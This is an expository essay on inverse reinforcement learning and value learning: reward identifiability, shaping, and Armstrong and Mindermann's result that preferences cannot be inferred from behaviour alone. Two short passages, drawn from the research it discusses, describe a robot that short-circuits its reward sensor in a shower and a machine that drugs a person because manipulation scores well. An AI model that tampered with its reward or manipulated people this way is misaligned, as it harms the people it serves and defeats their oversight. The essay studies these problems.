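If Maya always chooses optimally, her behaviour shows only that soup is better than curry, not by how much, so her reward for curry could be −1,000. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe every reward function that fits such behaviour. One can assign any value to each state. These values fix the expected rewards of the optimal actions, and the other actions can have any rewards low enough to keep them inferior. The theorem assumes that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out the zero reward for someone who never orders curry, because a zero reward would make every action optimal.

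An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always chooses the best option. In the Boltzmann rationality model, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. With β = 1, Maya orders curry on 31% of ordinary days and 14% of days after a curry. The logarithms of the odds are −0.8 and −1.8, which equal the differences in value between curry and the alternative. If Maya's reward were constant, she would order curry half the time. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore object to the common use of constant rewards as proof that rewards are never identifiable.

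But the margins do not determine the rewards, because both rewards in the table produce them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit. They use a closely related model in which the agent receives a bonus, with weight λ, for varying its choices. For any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the reward

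$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log \pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes the observed policy π optimal, where $\mathcal{T}$ gives the transition probabilities, and no other reward does. The function *v* is the value of each state to the agent, and the observed choices put no constraint on it. The canteen has four unknown rewards, two dishes in each of two states. The frequencies supply one number per state, so two unknowns remain. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is how good the day after a curry is compared with an ordinary day.

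If *v* is the same for every state, the formula reduces to λ log π plus a constant, which describes a person who ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make this choice. Such a method would infer that Maya simply prefers soup.

Recent theorems have extended this result without reducing the ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) again finds that every reward fitting the same noisy policy is a shaped version of the true one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an equivalent statement for very general, possibly infinite, sets of states and actions, where rewards can also differ on events of probability zero. Economists knew the problem from their models of repeated choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem to Thierry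 Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 work as well as to Cao and colleagues.

### When the ambiguity matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. A machine that orders Maya's lunch in the same canteen meets this condition, because both rewards recommend soup every day. But the machine could do this job by copying her orders, without inferring any reward. A main reason to infer a reward is to act well where there is nothing to copy. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting models. People change their decision rules when policy changes, so a forecast based on the old rules can fail.

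Suppose a new pill stops curry from spoiling the next day. Under the original reward, Maya should now eat curry every day and get 3 each time. A machine that has learned the shaped reward assigns 1.2 to curry and 2 to soup, so it keeps ordering soup. It has predicted her behaviour perfectly for years, but its choice now gives her a third less reward than curry would.

This mistake depends on how the machine stores the reward. The figure of 1.2 includes the aftermath of curry. If the machine keeps a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, the shaping formula gives curry followed by an ordinary day its correct value of 3. Shaping is then harmless in every environment with the same discount factor. But without the pill, curry was never followed by an ordinary day, so the evidence doesn't limit the reward for that combination, and the machine may have learned −100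 or 100.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a machine stores rewards in this way and learns only from behaviour, a reward can fit the old environment perfectly and still give any expected value to each action whose consequences have changed, even slightly. The theorem would not hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action, but we already saw in the pill example that shaping can mislead for those rewards too.

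Economists often make the reward unique by setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. If soup is the reference, curry gets −0.8 on ordinary days and −1.8 after a curry. This reward fits all of Maya's lunches, but it assumes that soup is equally good on both kinds of day, which is false under the original reward. It also leads to the wrong advice about the pill.

### Other environments and other people

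The pill can also supply the missing evidence, if the machine watches what Maya orders after taking it. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine the reward, as a function of state and action, up to an added constant. The person must have the same reward in both and choose noisily in the known way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same function as shaping it with another potential in the second. Comparing the canteen with and without the pill avoids this problem, but adding a second canteen with the same rules would not, however many lunches the machine observed there.

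Two environments can also be too similar to help in practice. If the pill works only one time in a hundred, small errors in the observed frequencies can cause errors more than a hundred times as large in the inferred reward. This is a problem of data, because longer observation reduces the errors.

An observer can also distinguish the two rewards by using a different discount factor. Suppose Maya's sister has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.4. She should alternate between curry and soup under the original reward, but eat soup every day under the shaped one. But an observer who wrongly assumes that the sisters share their tastes will infer a precise reward that neither of them has.

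A machine may not need the exact reward to act well in a new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 theorem about rewards learned from a set of environments. If the environments' transition tables are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the learned rewards transfer to new environments even if some ambiguity remains.

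The people observed need not be perfect either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies several imperfect demonstrators when the observer knows roughly how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose that for every reward that would lead the machine to lose at least some amount δ, some possible demonstrator's behaviour would rule it out. Then a finite number of demonstrators is enough to rule out all such rewards. This condition is demanding. A group of people who all make the same compromise does not satisfy it, and Maya's colleagues are such a group if they all avoid curry.

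If the person is also reacting to someone else, as Maya did when she chose bread because the machine cooked soup, the observer may need to see her respond to several strategies. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player leads and another follows. In these games, observing a single fixed pair of policies can be too little to recover the follower's reward, or even to predict her best responses closely.

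### Deadlines and choices that change nothing

A known end date can substitute for a second environment. On the eve of a fast, if Maya had no curry the day before and β = 1, she would order curry 73% of the time under the original reward and 31% under the shaped one. Her orders one day earlier also depend on how much she minds being in the spoilt state on the last day, so they determine the remaining unknown. Observing the last two lunches before many fasts therefore determines all four rewards, up to a constant.

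Kim and colleagues prove that in an environment without chance, where a person can get from any situation to any other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for a long enough horizon if and only if the lengths of all possible loops have no common divisor above 1. The canteen meets this condition because soup on an ordinary day leads to another ordinary day, which is a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is. These results assume the reward is the same every day. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward may change from day to day, the full ambiguity returns.

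A canteen that serves lunch in two halls on alternate days does not qualify. Every loop has an even length, and Maya never has a choice between the halls, so her orders cannot show which one she likes better. Behaviour reveals preferences only about things the person's choices can affect, which also rules out anything decided purely by chance. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. Similarly, if a coin toss decides whether the canteen plays jazz, Maya's orders reveal nothing about whether she likes jazz, even if it matters more to her than the food.

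### Experiments the learner chooses

Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments. In their least restrictive setting, the learner can choose any transition probabilities, the reward depends only on the state, and the person always acts optimally. The learner first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or switch to the other. The person's choice shows which of the two is at least as good. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

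For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. It adjusts the odds of each gamble by binary search, much as Lopez-Wild's machine did to measure the utility of soup. With 1,000 states and a tolerated error ε of 0.01, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, this takes fewer than 30 environments. The number of environments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states. This removes the experimental ambiguity down to ε, but the zero reward still fits the choices, because someone who cares about nothing could have made them.

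Nobody can rearrange Maya's life this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. They tested this on mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner could move the walls but not teleport the agent. Even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards from one maze was wrong by more than 5 on some square. They also prove that when the learner can use several mazes, a greedy strategy, which always picks the environment guaranteed to exclude the most candidate rewards, needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible one.

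A helpful machine may not be able to choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh, a machine acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever it does worse than the person would have, the person is surprised and shows it what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. The paper contrasts this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and the machine act together and the person can actively resolve the machine's uncertainty. The original version of that method used a single environment, so ambiguity about the person's reward remained.

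### Asking for comparisons

A machine can also show Maya two sequences of lunches and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited answers would reveal. The table covers the case where the noise in her answers is known, and leaves out events that cannot happen.

| What Maya compares | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Short sequences, with Boltzmann noise | Nothing |
| Whole futures from the possible starting states, with Boltzmann noise | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
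| Gambles over whole futures, without noise | The same shaping, and the unit |
| Short sequences, without noise | At least the unit; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones because their frequencies show how large the differences in reward are. If Maya prefers curry to soup 73% of the time, the gap is about 1. If the gap were 28, she would practically never choose soup. Perfect answers would be the same in both cases, so the machine could not always use them to work out whether to buy the closed box that contains either curry or salad. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

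Comparing whole futures does not distinguish the two rewards in the canteen if every future starts on an ordinary day. Under both rewards, soup forever beats one curry followed by soup forever by 0.8. Maya's choice between single lunches can reveal which reward is hers if she counts only the lunch itself, in which case she should prefer curry by 3 to 2. If she also thinks of tomorrow, she will prefer soup by 0.8, and a machine that treats her answer as being about the lunch alone will learn the shaped reward. The theorem guarantees a unique reward only if Maya and the machine interpret the question the same way.

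Developers of language models use comparisons of this kind to train reward models, programs that score answers as people would. Such a model may learn to score features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which a model can separate the features that matter from the rest. Among other things, the data must come from sufficiently varied environments, and the model's representation must contain both sets of features without loss. The relevant features are then identifiable up to a reversible recoding. Identifying them shows what the reward depends on, but does not by itself determine how much each feature affects the reward.

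### Why more computing does not help

If every possible observation has the same probability under two rewards, no method that uses only those observations can tell the rewards apart, even with a halting oracle. Suppose a Bayesian learner initially considers the shaped reward three times as likely as the original. It will still do so after a million observations, because each was equally probable under both rewards. A universal prior would only replace this ratio with one that depends on the choice of universal machine.

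The calculations are often easy. For a finite environment, Ng and Russell's conditions lead to a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, and Kim and colleagues' test for common divisors takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Deciding what to observe next is harder to compute. Amin and Singh could not, in general, compute the greedy choice of environment exactly, so they approximated it by sampling. A faster computer could therefore help a machine find the experiment that would reveal Maya's taste for curry, but someone would still have to carry out the experiment by offering her the pill.

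## Inferring preferences when the degree of rationality is unknown

The pill would reveal Maya's reward only to an observer who knows how she turns rewards into choices. Nobody knows this exactly. People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, often in systematic ways that a model of random noise doesn't capture. An observer therefore has to infer both what Maya wants and how well she pursues it from the same record.

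Christiano isolated this difficulty in his "easy goal inference problem", which gives a machine unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the obvious approach of looking for the simplest explanation of the table fails, and they prove a large part of their argument.

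### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a planner *p* and a reward function *R* with values between −1 and 1. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose the canteen offers cake and salad every day, and Maya always chooses cake. She may like cake more and choose what she likes, or she may prefer salad for her health but be unable to resist cake. A machine built to help her should serve cake in the first case and salad in the second.

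Their first theorem states that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, take any *R* and π, and let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π. In Maya's case this planner always takes cake, so it fits any values she might place on cake and salad. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. The only planners it rules out are those that can't produce her policy under any reward.

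Watching Maya in more environments helped when the observer knew how rational she was, but it does not help here, because the policy in the theorem already specifies what she would do in every situation she could face, with and without the pill. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

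### How much a machine can lose

The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. A machine that doesn't know the true reward might try to keep its largest possible regret small. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on this, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to planners. For any policy π that the machine follows,

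$$\max_{R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\frac12\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

So there is always some reward for which the machine's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The proof takes the reward *R* with the widest gap between the best achievable total, *M*, and the worst, *m*, and compares it with its negative, −*R*. If the machine's policy earns *V* under *R*, its regret is *M* − *V*. Under −*R*, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest regret possible, so one of them must be at least half of that.

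Suppose one of the two dishes is worth 1 to Maya and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it always serves cake, it may lose 2 at every lunch. If it alternates, it loses an average of 1 per lunch whichever dish she prefers, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, which states that if the set of possible rewards is varied enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some of them.

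Everitt and colleagues studied machines with unreliable reward signals. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If any kind of error is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the wrong reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets when it bakes cakes. An unknown planner causes the same problem, because it may distort the evidence about the reward in any way. One reviewer, in the reviews NeurIPS published in 2018, therefore saw little new in this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and considered the result on simplicity the paper's main contribution.

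The bound concerns the worst case, which may be very improbable. A machine that assigns a high probability to Maya liking cake can serve cake with little expected loss. Many "no free lunch" theorems like this one matter much less once the learner assumes that simple hypotheses are more probable than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this assumption does not help here.

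### Simple explanations that are no use

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that tell a machine nothing useful about what a person wants, and call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else.
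- The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-R_\pi$.

They also show how to reverse any compatible pair. For a planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that negates the reward and then does what *p* would do. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) then produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*), because the two sign changes cancel.

The table applies this to Maya's cake and also includes a more sensible explanation, in which the planner adds 1 to the reward of anything sweet before comparing the options.

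| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What this implies about Maya | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and takes cake out of habit | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | She wants cake and takes it | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | She hates cake and always does what she hates | Salad |
| Tempted by sugar | 0 | 0.6 | She prefers salad but can't resist cake | Salad |
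| Tempted by sugar, reversed | 0 | −0.6 | She prefers cake and gets it despite trying to choose badly | Cake |

The greedy pair looks sensible as an explanation of one choice, but not of everything Maya does. If she gets on the wrong bus, $R_\pi$ gives a reward of 1 for getting on the wrong bus. Under this pair she never makes a mistake, so a machine can do no better than copy her.

### Why they are about as short as any other explanation

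Armstrong and Mindermann compare pairs by their Kolmogorov complexity, written $K_L$ for programs in the language *L*. They show how to turn any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. First apply the planner to the reward, which gives π. Then there are three options: build the planner that always returns π and add a zero reward, build $R_\pi$ and add the greedy planner, or do the latter and reverse both signs. A fourth operation simply reverses both signs of the original pair. Call these operations $F_1$ to $F_4$. The language is *c*-reasonable if none of them ever adds more than *c* bits:

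$$K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R)\;\le\; c \quad\text{for every pair }(p,R)\text{ and }i=1,\dots,4$$

These operations are short in ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

To complete the proof, let (*p*, *R*) be the shortest pair compatible with Maya's policy. $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ turn it into the three degenerate pairs, so each of these is at most *c* bits longer than (*p*, *R*). $F_4$ turns any pair into its reverse, and applying it again restores the original, so a pair and its reverse differ in length by at most *c* bits.

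These results depend on *c*, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no numerical bound for it. They call a language reasonable if *c* seems intuitively small enough. The NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft pointed out that the constant could be large. Its size matters because under a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's, a difference of only 20 bits makes one pair about a million times as probable as another. A Bayesian learner with this prior might therefore be almost certain whether Maya's reward is *R* or −*R*. But its certainty would depend on details of the programming language, since a program that looks for the worst option is about as long as one that looks for the best.

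Choosing a suitable language cannot make the approach work either. Someone could design a language that represents the right pair with the single symbol "0", but they would first need to know the right pair.

### Is the explanation we would endorse longer?

The argument so far does not rule out that the explanation we would endorse is itself the shortest. The degenerate pairs would then be up to *c* bits longer, and a simplicity prior might reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but they only conjecture that the complexity of a reasonable pair "is not close to minimal". They say "reasonable" is hard to formalise, because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

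They give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation, whereas a degenerate pair implies that the person never errs, or errs by the same amount at every step.

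Second, a reasonable pair seems to contain choices that the person's behaviour does not determine. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about which answers to some gambling puzzles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

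The first argument shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the person's policy, which is itself very complicated. If Maya's brain has wants and then distorts them, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain those wants and distortions as separate parts. The indifferent planner would need that same program to calculate what she does, so it would be no simpler than the reasonable pair. A defender of the conjecture can reply that a reasonable pair also has to encode which of her actions are mistakes, though this takes few additional bits if the program already separates wants from distortions. Whether the conjecture is true depends on how brains work, and the theorems do not settle it.

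Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and *c* is 200. If the pair we would endorse takes 1,050,000 bits, the prior favours each degenerate pair over it by a factor of at least $2^{49800}$. If the pair we would endorse is the shortest, the prior may favour it over each degenerate pair by a factor of up to $2^{200}$. Whether the degenerate pairs are a serious threat therefore depends on whether the conjecture is true. In both cases, the reversed pair is within 200 bits of the pair we would endorse.

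Another objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. An empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event would also explain everything that happens in the world, yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success. Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to choose between this theory and general relativity to make a prediction. But two pairs that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different outcomes if a machine maximises their rewards. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. A machine meant to satisfy Maya's desires has to get them right even where they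 don't affect its predictions.

### Why a halting oracle would not help

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, but computing it would not solve this problem. A machine with a halting oracle could calculate the complexity of any pair exactly by going through all programs in order of length, using the oracle to skip those that never halt, and running the others until one printed the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's results already concern these exact lengths. The machine could calculate exactly how many bits separate Maya's reward from its reverse, but it could not determine from this which of the two is hers.

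More observations would not help either, for the same reason that they could not separate Maya's original reward from the shaped one. The limit remains even with unlimited data, unlimited time and an oracle, so it is a limit of information. Allowing an approximate answer does not remove it, because −*R* does not approximate *R*. The oracle would help only if the conjecture were false and the shortest pair were the one we would endorse. Computability would then be an obstacle to finding that pair.

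### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree with one another and with the person they are judging. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and stress that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines a company that wants to remove clickbait, meaning posts that people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. Programmers label some examples, train a neural network on them, and correct its mistakes. This may well work, but the label "clickbait" depends on the programmers' own view of what users really want, unlike the label "dog", which describes the picture. Armstrong thinks this is usually acceptable,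 because evolution has given people very similar assumptions. He expects trouble when the programmers' assumptions differ from the users', or when the network is given posts unlike those the programmers labelled.

Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name does little to help a machine infer preferences, because a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half may have a description almost as short. Such mixtures also satisfy a rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex. Limiting the complexity of only one of them does not help either, since in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward is trivial.

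A stronger assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the anti-greedy pair and any reversed pair whose planner does worse than chance. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that if we assume simple values and fairly competent behaviour, we at least get values that resemble the real ones. Armstrong doubted this. He argued that favouring simple values leads back towards inferring no preferences, and that treating every mistake as random noise leads to inferring the wrong ones.

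Everitt and colleagues obtain their positive results from a different assumption, that the machine knows some states in which the reward signal is reliable. For Maya, one might assume that she makes no mistakes about lunch when she is rested, informed and not hungry. The machine could then use her choices under those conditions to estimate her mistakes at other times, though someone still has to choose the conditions.

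The assumptions must also cover behaviour that the machine has caused. Suppose a machine could give Maya a drug that makes her want only plain rice. Two possible explanations for her behaviour afterwards are that her reward values rice once she is drugged, and that her reward is unchanged but the drug has overridden her. Suppose the machine gives the first explanation a probability of 1%. Without the drug, lunch is worth 0.5 to her under either explanation. With it, lunch is worth 1 under the first and 0.499 under the second, an expected value of about 0.504, so the machine gives her the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar calculation to show that even an improbable reward can make manipulation worthwhile. Even without such a reward, a machine can gain by overriding an irrational person, because it could turn them into a perfect maximiser of their own reward.

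Christiano similarly argued that the difficult part is modelling a person's mistakes. A machine with a perfectly accurate model of Maya's behaviour can imitate her, but to do better than she does, it needs a model of her mistakes. Predictive accuracy cannot show whether that model is good, because a bad one can also predict her behaviour perfectly. He thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

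### What people say

Asking Maya whether she would rather eat salad would not settle what she prefers, because her answers are also part of her policy and the theorem covers them. Suppose she says she would rather eat salad but eats cake. Under one planner, she is reporting her real wishes and giving in to cake, while under another, she is eating what she likes and saying what she thinks her doctor wants to hear.

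Believing what people say about their lives is a normative assumption too. Rohin Shah made this point in the discussion of his post *What is ambitious value learning?*, after a reader suggested asking people how they want their lives to go and then learning the rest of their values from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about their lives. He thought this was better than most models of error and might be good enough, but could still be wrong. For example, people may say they don't want machines to persuade them, even if some of the arguments would have helped them.

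Talking about preferences may also change them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) draws on cognitive science research suggesting that people construct their goals and preferences partly while being asked about them. Its method therefore keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language and revises it during the conversation. That seems a sensible way to help Maya, but she may have had no definite ranking of cake and salad before the machine asked.

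### Looking inside the brain

The theorem assumes that the machine's only evidence is the person's behaviour. Two programs can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so the inner workings of the brain could provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player who has a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She calls, and the hand ends. She may want to win money and believe that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe that his confidence means he will win. Her reward in the second case is the negative of her reward in the first.

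One version of Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which version Alice was running, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so the observer needs a rule for interpreting its signals. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would consider even a perfect model of the brain useless without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

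A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* questioned whether the distinction between a pair and its reverse exists in the brain. If a chess program looks for the move with the lowest score, but runs on hardware that stores positive numbers as negative ones and vice versa, its wires may carry the same signals as those of an ordinary program that looks for the highest score. The commenter concluded that "rational" and "anti-rational" describe our model of the machine, and suggested that good and bad experiences might differ in some physical way that would distinguish the two. If so, a brain scan might one day show that Maya enjoys cake. A machine inferring her preferences would still need some basis for treating enjoyment as what she wants, because she may care more about her health.

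### Counting computing time

A brain has to act quickly, so something like the speed prior may suit it better than a prior based on program length alone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, which add either the logarithm of the running time or the running time itself to the length of the program.

The indifferent pair is as short and fast as before, since its planner ignores the reward and runs Maya's policy. The greedy pair is slower if its planner compares cake with salad by calculating $R_\pi$ for each, because each calculation runs her policy once. With two dishes this doubles the time, which adds one bit to the logarithmic measure. With a thousand actions it adds about ten bits. This penalty disappears if the planner can read the reward's source code, detect that it is only a wrapper around Maya's policy, and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof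 that the results for the degenerate pairs still hold under both measures. But counting time might help against other bad explanations, such as programs that simulate an entire universe to find a record of Maya's choices.

### Rewarding goals that a person achieves well

A more promising approach compares the complexity of a goal with how well the person achieves it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define a program's intelligence relative to a goal as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well by that goal as the program does. The random policy is drawn from some baseline distribution, such as one that favours simple policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the program's intelligence is 10 bits.

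This suggests inferring a person's goals by looking for a goal on which the person scores many more bits than it takes to describe the goal. Every policy does equally well under a zero reward, so Maya scores 0. Under $-R_\pi$ she does as badly as possible, so every policy does at least as well, and she again scores 0. Under $R_\pi$ she scores high, because only a policy that copies everything she does can match her, but describing $R_\pi$ takes about as many bits as describing her policy, which cancels the gain. A goal such as "eat sweet things" takes few bits to describe, and she achieves it far more reliably than a random policy would.

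This method rejects all three degenerate pairs, so it does better than a prior based only on the combined length of planner and reward. It rejects them by assuming that people are unusually good at getting what they want, which is again a normative assumption. If Maya wants to resist cake and always fails, the method may assign her a preference for cake. Her other behaviour could correct this. For instance, if she asks the cook to hide the cake, a concern for her health explains more of what she does.

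Kosoy and Appel's full framework also has difficulty with human preferences because it requires that running more computations never makes the universe worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. When a reader objected that people can imagine worse outcomes and asked how the framework could model them, Kosoy replied "I don't know" and listed some possibilities.

### Language models as a source of shared assumptions

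Large language models may already contain many of the assumptions that people share. Their training data include many passages in which people explain what others want, excuse their mistakes or regret their own choices. A model that predicts such text well can also predict what most people would conclude about a woman like Maya, who eats cake every day and asks the cook to hide it. This is consistent with the theorem, because a programmer who counts the model's answer as what Maya wants has still made a normative assumption. That assumption is short to write down because the training data supply the detail.

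*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests some of this ability with experiments in which an agent moves towards one of several restaurants and the model must infer which ones the agent prefers. In the full method, a language model generates possible preferences and estimates which actions each would make likely, and the program then updates the probabilities of these preferences. In a first study, the method could generate suitable hypotheses and draw appropriate conclusions from the agent's actions. A second study compared six set-ups that all used the same list of hypotheses. Three used all or part of the new method, one prompted a language model to reason step by step, one prompted it for a direct answer, and one used exact Bayesian inference without a language model. The researchers varied which restaurants were open and where the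 agent went, and ran each combination of set-up, language model and path five times.

The exact Bayesian model is the standard of success here, but it also has to assume a planner. If an agent walks past an open restaurant to reach another, we infer that it prefers the second only because we assume it is trying to get what it likes. If the agent were anti-rational, the same behavior would mean that it prefers the first. Agreement with the Bayesian model would therefore show that a language model makes the assumption almost everyone makes in this case. Maya's cake would be a harder test, since people may disagree about whether she is weak-willed or just likes cake. Researchers could describe such cases to language models and to people from different cultures, then compare their answers.

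Even a model with the right assumptions may apply them too early. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* cites evidence that language-model agents struggle in long conversations because they make early assumptions that lead to poor results. For example, a machine that infers on the first day that Maya loves cake may never ask why she wants the cook to hide it.

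## Models of bounded rationality

The impossibility results for unknown planners place no restrictions on a person's planner. In practice, an observer can infer preferences from behaviour by assuming a model of how people fall short of perfect choice, with a few unknown parameters. The model supplies assumptions that the behaviour alone does not, so the accuracy of the inferred preferences depends on the accuracy of the model.

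### Noise and bias

The most common description is Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks action *a* in state *s* is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take *a* now and choose well afterwards. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they take the best action more and more reliably. As before, the logarithm of the odds between two actions, divided by β, gives the difference in *Q*.

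The formula allows for mistakes but assumes that the better option is always the more likely choice. Suppose again that salad is worth 0.6 to Maya and cake 0, but that sugar adds 1 to the cake's appeal. With β = 5, she takes cake on 88% of days. The logarithm of those odds is 2, and an observer who uses the formula divides this by β and concludes that cake is worth 0.4 more to her than salad, when it is worth 0.6 less. After 1,000 lunches, the standard error of this estimate is only about 0.02, and more data would only narrow it further around the wrong value. An observer who knew about the effect of sugar would subtract 1 from the estimate and get the correct difference from the same record.

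### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds two such biases to the planner. Its agents choose by the Boltzmann formula, but they may have false beliefs and may divide a reward that is *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. Psychologists call this division hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds as a reward comes closer. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, the agent prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, which counts as only \$55. If both rewards are 30 days further away, they count as \$3.23 and \$3.44, so the agent prefers the \$110. A constant discount factor never causes such a reversal.

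Suppose cake gives Maya a utility of 3 at once and −2 an hour later, while salad gives her nothing at once and 2 an hour later. With *k* = 1 and delay measured in hours, cake is worth 2 to her at the counter and salad 1. Four hours earlier, cake is worth 0.27 and salad 0.33. A naive Maya plans to have salad but takes the cake when she walks past it. A sophisticated Maya foresees this and takes the back stairs to the salad bar to avoid the cake.

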